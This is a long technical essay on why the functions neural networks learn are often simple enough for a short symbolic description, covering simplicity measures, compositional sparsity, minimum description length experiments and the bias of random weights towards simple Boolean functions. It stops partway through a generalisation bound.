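# Why the concepts neural networks learn are often simple enough for a short symbolic description

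## What the claim says and how simplicity is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how each layer combines its inputs. Small research networks have thousands of weights, and large language models have billions. Training usually sets them by gradient descent, which shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples, many thousands of times over. This procedure doesn't require the result to be simple enough for a person to write down. Yet some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, assume that much of what a network has learned can be expressed as a formula, a few rules or a short program.

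Here, a concept is anything a trained network has learned to compute. It may be a rule that maps inputs to outputs, a joint effect of several inputs, or a variable that exists only inside the network, such as a running count. A symbolic abstraction of a concept is a formula, rule set or program that reproduces it to a stated accuracy on a stated set of inputs.

Suppose a network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and has learned to output 1 when the first two are both 1, except that it errs on two of the 128 possible inputs. The formula "x1 AND x2" describes the task perfectly, but its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the network's own outputs, right or wrong, is 126 out of 128, or 98.4%. Listing the two exceptions would raise the fidelity to 100% but add seven bits each to the description. If a test set included neither exception, the formula alone would have a measured fidelity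 of 100%.

### Function, mechanism and readability

The assumption covers three statements that are easy to confuse. The first is that the network's function, the table of its outputs for all inputs, has a short description. The second is that the mechanism producing those outputs consists of a few orderly steps. The third is that people can follow the description once somebody has written it. Evidence for one of these statements does not establish the others.

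Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms. Parity, for example, is the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. To compute it on seven bits, one network could keep a single internal variable that flips with every 1 in the input. Another could devote a separate neuron to each of the 64 inputs that contain an odd number of 1s, and output 1 whenever one of these neurons fires. The function is equally simple in both networks, but the second implements it as a lookup table. An experiment that records only inputs and outputs could not tell them apart.

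A mechanism can also be simple but hard to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that learned hierarchical equality: given two pairs of objects, it judges whether both pairs contain matching objects or neither does. Researchers looked for a symbolic algorithm that is a causal abstraction of this network, meaning that its variables correspond to parts of the network and that changing a part has the effect the algorithm predicts. They found none when they used sets of neurons as the parts. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that a variable could be a direction across many neurons, was enough to reveal the algorithm.

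*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related result: an equation built from symbolic structures closely approximates the internal representations of a variety of networks. However, all of the tasks were fully systematic, meaning that a simple program would solve each of them perfectly. The paper considers most tasks involving naturalistic language only partly systematic and leaves them to future work. The close fit therefore comes from tasks that were already known to have a short program.

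A description can be short relative to the network and still be hard to read. A program much smaller than a network with a billion weights can still run to a million lines, and a heavily compressed file is short but illegible. There may also be no human word for what the program computes. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and thinks it likely that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He also sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. A formula that only matches the model's outputs meets neither condition, because it does not refer to any part of the model.

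### Measures of simplicity

The most general measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. For a function from seven bits to one, the obvious language is the truth table, which lists the output for each of the 2^7 = 128 inputs and so takes 128 bits. A made-up language could do better for some functions by offering a choice of formats, with two bits at the front to announce which one follows:

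- a gate format, in which five bits pick a pair of inputs and four bits pick one of the 16 possible functions of that pair;
- a count format for functions that depend only on how many inputs are 1, with one bit for each possible count from zero to seven;
- the plain truth table for everything else.

In this language "x1 AND x2" takes 11 bits and parity takes 10. Nearly all other functions take 130, slightly more than before.

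The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of its shortest description in a general-purpose programming language. No algorithm can compute it for every object, so in practice one can find upper bounds but seldom the exact value. It also depends on the language, although only up to a constant: the values in any two general-purpose languages differ by no more than the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for very long objects, but for a table of 128 bits it can be longer than the table itself. The made-up language shows the effect on a small scale, since removing its count format would lengthen the description of parity from 10 bits to about 130.

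Experimenters therefore use substitutes that a computer can calculate. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) treats the truth table as a string of bits and applies Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the words a compression algorithm adds to its dictionary as it processes the string. The count depends somewhat on the order in which the table lists the inputs, but the distortion is negligible with numerical order. Another substitute is the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares these two measures and entropy on functions of seven bits. Entropy is much cruder, since it depends only on the proportion of ones among the outputs. It gives parity the highest possible complexity score because exactly half of parity's outputs are 1.

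Average sensitivity measures something else, namely how jumpy a function is. For a function f of n bits,

s(f) = (1/2^n) · Σ over all inputs x of the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

The result lies between 0 and n. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) divide it by n to get the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. Sampling gives a good estimate of this probability, which is a practical advantage over Kolmogorov complexity. For inputs longer than ten bits, they average over 10,000 random strings.

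The remaining measures come from writing the function as a polynomial, which can be done for any function of bits. With inputs coded as 0 and 1, AND is x1·x2, and the parity of two bits is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. The degree is the largest number of variables in any term. Each term with several variables represents an interaction, an effect those variables have only in combination, and the number of variables in the term is the interaction's order. We can then count a function's interactions, look at their orders, and check whether only a few of them matter.

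The number of terms depends on the coding, but the degree does not. If −1 and +1 replace 0 and 1, parity shrinks to a single product of all the variables and AND grows to four terms. In the ±1 coding, average sensitivity equals the average order of the terms, weighted by the squares of their coefficients. For AND, the four coefficients all have size 1/2 and the orders are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average sensitivity is 1.

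### Three functions of seven bits

| Function | Bits in the made-up language | Average sensitivity | Degree | Terms, 0/1 coding | Terms, ±1 coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Parity | 10 | 7 | 7 | 127 | 1 |
| Typical random table | 130 | about 3.5 | 7 in about 93% of cases | about 96 | about 119 |

Flipping x1 changes the output of AND only when x2 is 1, and flipping x2 changes it only when x1 is 1. Each happens for half of all inputs, and the other five variables never matter, so the sensitivity of AND is 1. Every flip changes the output of parity, so its sensitivity is 7. In a table filled by coin tosses, each flip changes the output with probability one half, so the average sensitivity is 3.5, and few random tables differ from that average by more than 0.5. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* reports the same concentration on a scale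 from 0 to 1, where nearly all functions with randomly assigned outputs score about 0.5 and parity is the most difficult function.

By description length, then, parity is as simple as AND, but by sensitivity and degree it is more complex than random noise. The second ranking makes sense because knowing six of the seven bits gives no information about the parity of all seven. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) states more generally that no linear combination of functions whose interactions involve fewer than all n bits can approximate parity better than chance. A learner that builds up its answer from small groups of inputs therefore makes no progress on parity until it considers all n bits together.

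Parity is also less unusual than it looks. In *On the distribution of sensitivities of symmetric Boolean functions*, Butler, Sasao and Nagayama (2023) studied functions that depend only on the number of ones, using the maximum sensitivity over all inputs instead of the average. Most such functions reach the highest possible value, n. Of the 256 such functions on seven bits, each of which has a ten-bit description in the made-up language, 230 have at least one input where flipping any single bit changes the output. Butler and his co-authors conclude that sensitivity is of limited use as a complexity measure for this class.

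The measures agree better in the opposite direction. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, though the converse does not always hold. But the correspondence is loose for small inputs. A function that outputs 1 on nine scattered inputs, no two of them one flip apart, has an average sensitivity of 0.98, almost the same as that of AND, yet specifying those nine inputs takes about 44 bits unless they follow a pattern.

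A function's sensitivity score also does not determine how well a network will learn it. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* found that, within one class of functions, its score agreed well with generalisation, the ability to give correct outputs on new inputs. Across classes, functions with the same score generalised differently on average. An experiment that finds a preference for low sensitivity therefore has not found a preference for short programs, so it matters which measure each result used.

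### How rare short descriptions are

There are 2^128 functions from seven bits to one, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. There are only 2^101 − 1 bit strings of at most 100 bits, and each can describe at most one function. Therefore, fewer than one function in 2^27, or about 134 million, can have a description that short. This bound holds for any description language, though the choice of language affects which functions are simple.

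Training data rule out many functions but still leave many that fit. If the examples fix the outputs for 100 of the 128 inputs, 2^28 functions fit them perfectly, one for every way of filling in the other 28 outputs. A learner that chose among these at random would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. When a network fills in the missing outputs correctly, in line with a short rule, something must have favoured that rule over some 268 million functions that fit the examples equally well.

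The count treats all functions as equally likely, so any explanation has to include a reason why they aren't. The tasks people care about may be far from random tables of inputs and outputs. Random settings of the weights may produce some functions far more often than others, and gradient descent may reach certain functions early and stop there. These explanations are compatible, but they mainly concern which function a network computes. A preference for simple functions would not by itself guarantee that the network computes them with an orderly mechanism.

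### Who relies on the claim

Tegmark and Omohundro's safety proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) depends on being able to turn learned algorithms into ordinary code. They want powerful AI systems to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The hardware would be built to run nothing else. For many tasks, neural networks now discover better algorithms than people do, but they store them in a form nobody can inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore use a network to learn the algorithm, then replace the network with ordinary code before deployment.

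They argue that this should work because a network's power comes from being differentiable. Gradient descent can improve a network in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs would have to cover exponentially many separate candidates. This advantage ends once learning is over, and they expect conventional software to then do the same job with no loss of performance.

They see two routes for the conversion. A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI system could extract it from the first one's trained network. The second route automates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's internal algorithm from its weights and activity. Their proposed benchmark is to train networks on data from known algorithms, such as the sorting method Quicksort, and ask researchers to recover the algorithm from the network alone.

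Such a plan does not require people to read the resulting code. They would keep control of the specification, and a small, trustworthy program would check the proof. The checker for the Metamath proof system, for example, takes 300 lines of Python. But the code does need to be compact or modular enough for a proof to be found, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length.

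It also requires that a good algorithm exists and can be separated from the weights, but there is little support for this. Tegmark and Omohundro cite conference talks on circuits and modules that recur in language models. In the same paper, they call the inner workings of these models far too messy for easy verification and list automating the extraction of such algorithms among the open problems.

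*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay published in January 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further and uses the claim to explain why deep learning works at all. It hypothesizes that training a deep network amounts to a tractable search for simple, compositional programs that explain the data. The model for this search is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and even approximations take exponential time. The essay conjectures that gradient descent reaches the same kind of solution by an entirely different method.

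The essay defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. Without that limit, a piece could access every input at once and be a lookup table. The values passed between pieces may be continuous. A network's layers are not evidence for the hypothesis, because the architecture is like a blank programmable chip and the hypothesis is about the circuit that training configures on it. The definition alone excludes very little, since all 2^128 functions of seven bits can be built from two-input gates. The hypothesis is substantive only because it also requires the pieces to be few, so it needs a measure of simplicity.

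The essay acknowledges that the cases in which researchers have recovered an algorithm show only that networks can learn such programs, not that they always do or that they have a consistent bias towards simplicity. Results this clear are very rare, which the author attributes to tools that analyse networks at the wrong level of organisation. There is also no accepted definition of a program within a continuous space of weights. Weights that implement one program can change smoothly into weights that implement another, with no point that marks the change. Researchers also have not yet explained how a procedure that takes only small local steps could find good programs where exhaustive search is hopeless.

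In the comments on the essay, one reader proposed replacing "short programs" with "simple functions", arguing that generalisation depends only on the function a network computes. The author disagreed. A function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent works only with the implementation currently in the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can develop differently under further training. Another reader pointed out that simplicity depends on the background language, and that anything complex becomes simple in a suitably chosen one. A hypothesis that both networks and the world favour simplicity therefore has to specify a language in which this is true, and the reader said people had worked on this problem for some time without a clear solution.

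Parity is also a somewhat difficult case for the hypothesis. Six two-input gates in a row compute it for seven bits, and each additional bit requires one more gate, so by the essay's definition it is a short program at any length. The essay acknowledges in its discussion that parities are easy to learn for an ideal learner that weighs all settings of the weights, but hard for gradient descent. Pseudorandom functions are an even harder case. They have compact programs, but their outputs look like noise, and if training could find them in a reasonable time, it could also break modern cryptography. Gradient descent therefore cannot simply be searching for the shortest program.

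## How structure in the data makes short descriptions pay

Part of the simplicity of learned functions must come from the tasks, as a counting argument shows. A network with W weights, each stored in b bits, has at most 2^(W·b) weight settings, so it can represent at most that many functions. There are 2^(2^n) functions from n bits to one, so an architecture that could represent all of them would need at least 2^n / b weights. At 16 bits per weight, that minimum is 8 weights for functions of seven bits, but about 8 × 10^28 for functions of a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image.

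Real networks classify photographs with far more inputs and far fewer weights. The functions they compute must therefore belong to a tiny subset of all functions, and because the networks predict well, some function in that subset must closely approximate the task. We can't tell from the count what the functions in the subset have in common.

### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio, a learning theorist at MIT, has argued with various co-authors that the common property is compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is composed of smaller functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs, and the number of these functions grows at most polynomially in d (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025, *Position*). Poggio (2025) gives the product of eight numbers as an example in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and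 Neural Approximation*. Multiplying the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes seven multiplications with two inputs each.

Deep networks can exploit this structure because later layers can combine the results of earlier ones. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. A deep network whose connections follow the function's parts needs only about d·ε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the network with one hidden layer may need ten billion parameters, while the deep network needs about a thousand.

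Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the new content of a tape cell depends only on a few nearby symbols and the machine's internal state. A small logic gate can compute each update, and a run with polynomially many steps needs only polynomially many gates. In a paper that lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, Poggio then replaces each gate, which has at most three inputs, with a small neural network. The combined network has polynomial size and computes the function to any chosen precision.

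Because this theorem covers nearly every task anyone would give a computer, it only weakly limits how long a description can be. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A circuit whose size is the square of that number has about 9.4 million gates. If each gate has two inputs, specifying its type and connections takes about 50 bits, so specifying the whole circuit takes roughly 475 million. The circuit is compositionally sparse by the definition, but it is far too long to count as a short formula.

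*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether real prediction targets are compositionally sparse, and offers as a counterexample the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. A handful of functions with few inputs each can't determine that path. But a simulation can approximate it by repeatedly computing the pull between each pair of bodies, adding up the pulls and moving every body a small step. Over a fixed time and at a fixed precision, this takes a great many operations, but each has few inputs. The path therefore meets the formal definition of compositional sparsity, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that real tasks have few parts, which is the claim a short description needs.

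The theorem also covers only what networks can represent, not what they can learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of inputs and outputs. Many narrower classes of functions are learnable, and learning becomes much easier when the data include intermediate results. For parity, if the data include the running result after each bit, the network only has to learn one function with two inputs and four cases, and apply it repeatedly. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that ordinary text contains many such intermediate steps, and that this may help explain how language models learn to reason.

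Two open questions matter for anyone who wants to write down what a network has learned. The first is whether gradient descent can find the intermediate parts of a function without help from the architecture or an explicit penalty on dense connections. The second is which decomposition a trained network will use, since a function usually has several. For example, the gates that compute parity can form a chain or a tree of pairs, and the theory does not predict which arrangement the network will use. A correct decomposition of the function may therefore be a wrong description of how the network computes it.

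Structures other than compositional sparsity would also explain why networks of feasible size succeed. The inputs may lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the space around them, as photographs do among all possible arrays of pixels. Or the output may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, an assumption called the multi-index model. Danhofer and colleagues discuss both alternatives and say the first may complement their own account. Either structure would reduce the number of parameters a network needs, but the output could still be a complicated function of the few remaining variables.

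### Why the shortest network would generalise

Even if a short program produced the data, a network fitted to some examples may not agree with the program on the rest. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove that the network will agree if the learner picks the one with the shortest description among all networks that fit those examples.

Simple neural programs are written in a small language whose variables hold non-negative integers or truth values. A program can add, subtract, compare, multiply by constants, choose between two values and run loops with a counter. Multiplying two variables takes a loop of additions. The language has no arrays or open-ended "while" loops, and the number of variables cannot grow with the input.

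Any such program can be translated into a network. Each variable has its own neuron, and most statements become one or two layers. A loop becomes a block of identical layers, repeated as often as the largest possible number of passes, with a switch that leaves the variables unchanged once the loop's counter reaches its limit. The network can be enormous, but its description stays short because the notation allows "repeat this block k times", and writing k takes about log2 k bits. For a program with L statements and V variables, none of which exceeds B, the description length is at most a constant times L³V² log B.

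The theorem then gives a sufficient number of examples:

n = (c · L³V² · ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the program. Suppose the learner is given n independent examples with correct outputs and selects the shortest network that fits them all. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, that network errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

In outline, the proof relies on the limited number of networks whose descriptions are no longer than that of the program's own network. A network that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of matching all n examples. With enough examples, probably none of these short networks errs that often and still matches them all. The selected network is one of these short networks and matches every example, so it probably errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

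If descriptions are plain bit strings, there are fewer than 2^1001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. About 70,000 examples, or roughly 70 per bit, are enough for a learner to be 99% sure that every one of these descriptions that fits the data has an error below 1%. This result doesn't depend on what the descriptions mean or how the learner found one.

Chatterjee and Sudijono apply their theorem to prime numbers. A program of 11 statements and 9 variables can test whether a number is prime by multiplying pairs of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. Given n random numbers up to N, each with the correct answer, the network with the shortest description that fits the data has an average error of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" is wrong for only about 1/ln N of the numbers, so the bound is informative only when n is much larger than (ln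 N)².

For large N this is a tiny share of all the numbers, but the constants are large. L³V² is about 108,000 for this program, so even if c were 1, an error of 1% on numbers up to a million would require about 300 million examples, far more than the million numbers available. The theorem shows how the need for data grows with program length, but it can't be used to predict how many examples a practical experiment would take.

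No practical method satisfies the theorem's main condition, which is that the network be the shortest one that fits the examples. Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to find that network except to try them all, and they state that the theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent. The guarantee also covers only the network's outputs on inputs like those in the sample, not whether it works like the original program. If the examples happened to include only composite numbers, the shortest fitting network would output "not prime" for everything.

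The theorem also assumes noiseless data. Chatterjee and Sudijono extend it to samples in which a fraction ρ of the outputs are wrong. A network that has to fit every example must then store each wrong output as an exception, which lengthens the description. For the prime numbers, their bound on the network's error levels off at ρ plus a term proportional to the square root of ρ·ln N, however large the sample. A learner would not have to store the wrong outputs if it could leave some outputs unexplained, but something would have to stop it from leaving too many.

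### Paying for the model and for its mistakes

The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen introduced in the 1970s, measures both a model and its errors in bits. It can be explained with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model that assigns each possible label a probability, then uses the model to encode the actual labels. An efficient code uses −log2 p bits for a label to which the model gave probability p, so a label takes very few bits when the model confidently predicted it and many when the model confidently predicted a different one.

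Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this two-part code as a theory of which features a network will learn. For a model p and N examples, the total cost is

L(p) + Σ over all examples of −log2 p(y|x),

where L(p) is the description length of the model in bits. On average, each term of the sum consists of two amounts. One is the entropy of the label given the input, the randomness that even a perfect model could not remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p), the number of extra bits the sender pays for using p instead of the true probabilities. The entropy is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison. The best model is the one that minimises

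L(p) + N · D(p).

The sender transmits the model once, but the excess bits needed to encode the labels grow with every example. Suppose a simple model takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.10 excess bits per example, while a complex one takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.02. If the labels contain no noise, the models typically give the correct label a probability of about 93% and 98.6%, respectively. For N examples, the totals are equal when 1,000 + 0.10·N = 5,000 + 0.02·N, which gives N = 4,000 / 0.08 = 50,000. The complex model gives the shorter total description only when there are more examples than that.

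| Examples | Guessing at random | 1,000-bit model | 5,000-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 bits | 1,050 bits | 5,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 5,200 bits |
| 50,000 | 50,000 bits | 6,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| 200,000 | 200,000 bits | 21,000 bits | 9,000 bits |

Guessing needs almost no model but uses a full bit for every two-valued label. It gives the shortest total description up to about 1,100 examples, so for very small samples the sender does better to transmit the labels as they are than to use even the simple rule.

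In general, the crossover data set size equals the difference between the two models' description lengths divided by the difference between their excess bits per example. It is larger when the rival model is more complex and smaller when the simple model is less accurate. One can test these predictions on networks trained on data sets of different sizes.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues built a task in which they could control both quantities. A network classifies handwritten digits in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels as "below 5" or "5 or more". Each image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In one environment, green goes with the label "below 5" and red with "5 or more"; the other reverses the colours. Some versions of the task also include a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column, drawn from a separate list for each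 environment.

In the first scenario, three quarters of the images come from one environment and there is no watermark. Colour is then a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. It gives the right label for 75% of the images, with about 0.81 excess bits per image. The digit's shape always gives the right label but takes longer to learn. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is large.

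In the second scenario, the two environments are equally common, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. Shape predicts only 85% of the labels correctly, because the other 15% are wrong. A network that memorises 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment, can infer the environment, which together with colour determines every label, including the wrong ones. Shape now has the shorter description, and the theory predicts that networks will use it with moderate amounts of data and switch to the watermark with more.

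To compute the predicted switch, Marty and colleagues needed a description length for each feature. They estimated it by prequential coding, which avoids writing down the weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle every feature except one, so that a network can learn only from that feature.
2. Train a network on a small block of examples and use it to encode the labels of the next block.
3. Add the new block to the training data, train a fresh network, and repeat with larger and larger blocks.
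4. Add up the bits spent in excess of what the final network would have needed.

The sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. A feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

They then trained new networks on the original images at many sample sizes, averaging over ten runs for small samples and three for large ones. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The observed switch was the sample size at which shuffling the second feature first lowered accuracy more than shuffling the first feature did.

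In both scenarios, the networks switched cues in the predicted order and at the predicted sample sizes. Marty and colleagues then varied the noise in the colours and digits, and varied the number of watermarks from 1 to 100 per environment. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. With noisier colours, the networks switched to shape at smaller sample sizes. With more watermarks, they kept using shape up to larger sample sizes. The watermark result means that a preference for simplicity can also protect a network from unreliable cues if those cues are complex, although adding data removed this protection.

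The agreement is strong evidence for the trade-off, but the description lengths are not independent of the networks, because Marty and colleagues measured them by how fast a network of the same kind learns each feature alone. The experiment shows that learning speed on separate features predicts which one a network uses when both are present. It does not show that the trained networks had short descriptions in any other language, and nobody wrote out their weights as rules. The evidence covers which features the learned function depends on, but not the mechanism that computes it.

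The experiments were also limited to simple images and small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts a sudden switch between features because it compares models that each use a separate set of features, but the real networks shifted gradually and used both features near the crossover. In realistic tasks, where many features each weakly predict the label, there may be no single switch.

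### Ordinary training does not minimise description length

The networks in this experiment were trained to minimise prediction error with a slight penalty on large weights, and description length was not part of the objective. They still behaved roughly like optimal compressors on those tasks, but results from work on formal languages differ.

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) examines one simple language for which an exactly correct network exists. That network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with L1 or L2 penalties on large weights, early stopping, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Replacing the objective with total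 description length makes the correct network an optimum.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), Abudy, Well and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, started training networks from perfect solutions. Training with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty moved the networks away from those solutions. An objective based on description length selected the perfect solutions over approximations, whichever optimisation method the team used.

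Weight penalties are a poor substitute for description length because they measure the size of a number instead of how many digits it takes to write down. For example, a weight of 1,000 needs only ten bits, while the much smaller 0.4137219 needs more than twice as many. The frequencies in a finite sample also differ by chance from the true ones, and a network can usually lower its training error a little by fitting these differences with small adjustments to many weights. Such adjustments barely increase an ordinary weight penalty, but specifying them takes many bits.

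The two sets of findings are compatible, because a network can select between colour and shape as a compressor would and still use thousands of unnecessary digits to implement the selection. The formal languages are more relevant to someone who wants to extract an exact rule, since in that case the rule exists and ordinary training moves the network away from it.

### More data can justify more complex concepts

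The two-part code favours the simplest model that the amount of data can justify, and each additional example justifies more complexity. A refinement that saves a millionth of a bit per example saves only 0.05 bits on a data set of 50,000 examples, which is less than it takes to describe the refinement. On a trillion examples it saves a million bits, so it shortens the total code even if its description takes 900,000 bits.

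How far this growth continues depends on the source of the data. If one short program produced all the data, as in the theorem on simple neural programs, the best model stops growing once it matches that program. If the data contain ever more regularities, each rarer or weaker than the last, the best model keeps growing, because with enough data another regularity becomes worth including. Text written by millions of people about the world seems closer to this second case. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network can adopt a complex model after fewer examples because it has already absorbed part of what the model requires, though their experiments did not include pretrained networks.

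Limited computation can make the learned description even longer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies the two-part code to learners with a fixed time limit. It selects the program that runs within the limit and minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure such a learner can extract. The remaining bits count as noise. Coin tosses and pseudorandom outputs both have almost no epiplexity, even though short programs can generate the pseudorandom outputs.

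A tight limit on computation can also increase the amount of structure there is to learn. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a player with unlimited time could use them to work out the best move in any position. A player with limited time has to learn openings, typical threats and thousands of positional patterns, none of which appear in the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that a model can similarly learn more information than was contained in the process that generated its data. What a network learns may therefore need a long description even when the task has a very short one.

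## Why most weight settings give simple functions

Many functions can fit a network's examples, and structure in the data does not explain why the network ends up with a simple one. The way weights map to functions may explain it. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so even random weights produce those functions much more often.

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates this. It outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Both weights are drawn from the same bell curve, centred on zero. If both are positive, the neuron computes OR, and if both are negative, it always outputs 0. If only w1 is positive, the neuron copies x1 when w1 is larger in size than w2, and computes "x1 AND NOT x2" when w1 is smaller. If only w2 is positive, the same holds with the inputs swapped.

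| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1/4 |
| x1 OR x2 | 1/4 |
| Copy x1 | 1/8 |
| Copy x2 | 1/8 |
| x1 AND NOT x2 | 1/8 |
| x2 AND NOT x1 | 1/8 |
| Each of the other ten functions | 0 |

Larger networks have too many cases to work through by hand, so researchers draw all the weights at random, record the network's output for every possible input, and repeat this many times. The share of draws that give a function f estimates P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes f.

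### What the bound on P(f) proves

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis published an upper bound on such probabilities for a broad class of maps. Camargo and Louis then applied it to neural networks with Guillermo Valle-Pérez in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

K(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a were 1 and b were 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would have a probability of at most about one in a million, and each further bit would halve that limit.

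The bound holds because a function that appears often has a short description. Given a description of the architecture and of the random draw, one can calculate how often each function appears and assign shorter code words to the more frequent ones. A function with probability P gets a code word of about −log2 P bits, so its shortest description is at most about that long, plus the description of the architecture. A function that appears once in a thousand draws therefore needs only about ten bits beyond the description of the architecture, and a function that needs many more bits must be rarer.

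The argument requires an architecture whose description is much shorter than K(f), and a map that sends many weight settings to the same function. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (2019) that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only functions whose complexity is large enough. The version that uses a computable estimate of complexity works remarkably well in small systems, but theorists do not fully understand why. The proved version probably gives no useful limit on P(f) for functions of seven bits. Their truth tables have 128 bits, and a program that simulates a network is likely to be longer than that, which would put the upper limit on P(f) above 1.

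The bound also does not establish whether networks have any bias. It would still hold if all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each with a probability of 2^−128. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument only describes the form a bias must take if there is one. The bound does not guarantee that simple functions are common, either. The two-input neuron never computes parity, although parity has a very short description. The case for a bias therefore depends on experiments and on proofs about particular networks.

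### Sampling networks with seven inputs

In their first experiment, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. The hidden neurons applied ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The team checked that this network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions, then sampled as many as ten billion random weight settings.

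Some functions appeared again and again in the ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 7 × 10^18. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), a pattern known as Zipf's law. The constant 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, so the formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the pattern holds for every rank, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but at most ten of these can be observed in ten billion draws, and the others are extrapolated.

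All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Frequency also correlated with the length of the shortest Boolean expression and with two measures related to sensitivity, and the choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference. The team also sampled weights for a larger network, a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images), and recorded only the labels it gave to 1,000 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by how many images lie close to a point with a different label.

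These experiments concern which functions networks compute, not how they compute them. Most weight settings that compute a frequent function are random numbers with no visible organisation.

The frequencies matter for learning because they limit the error on new inputs. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If a learner draws random weights until they fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, its expected error ε satisfies

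−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

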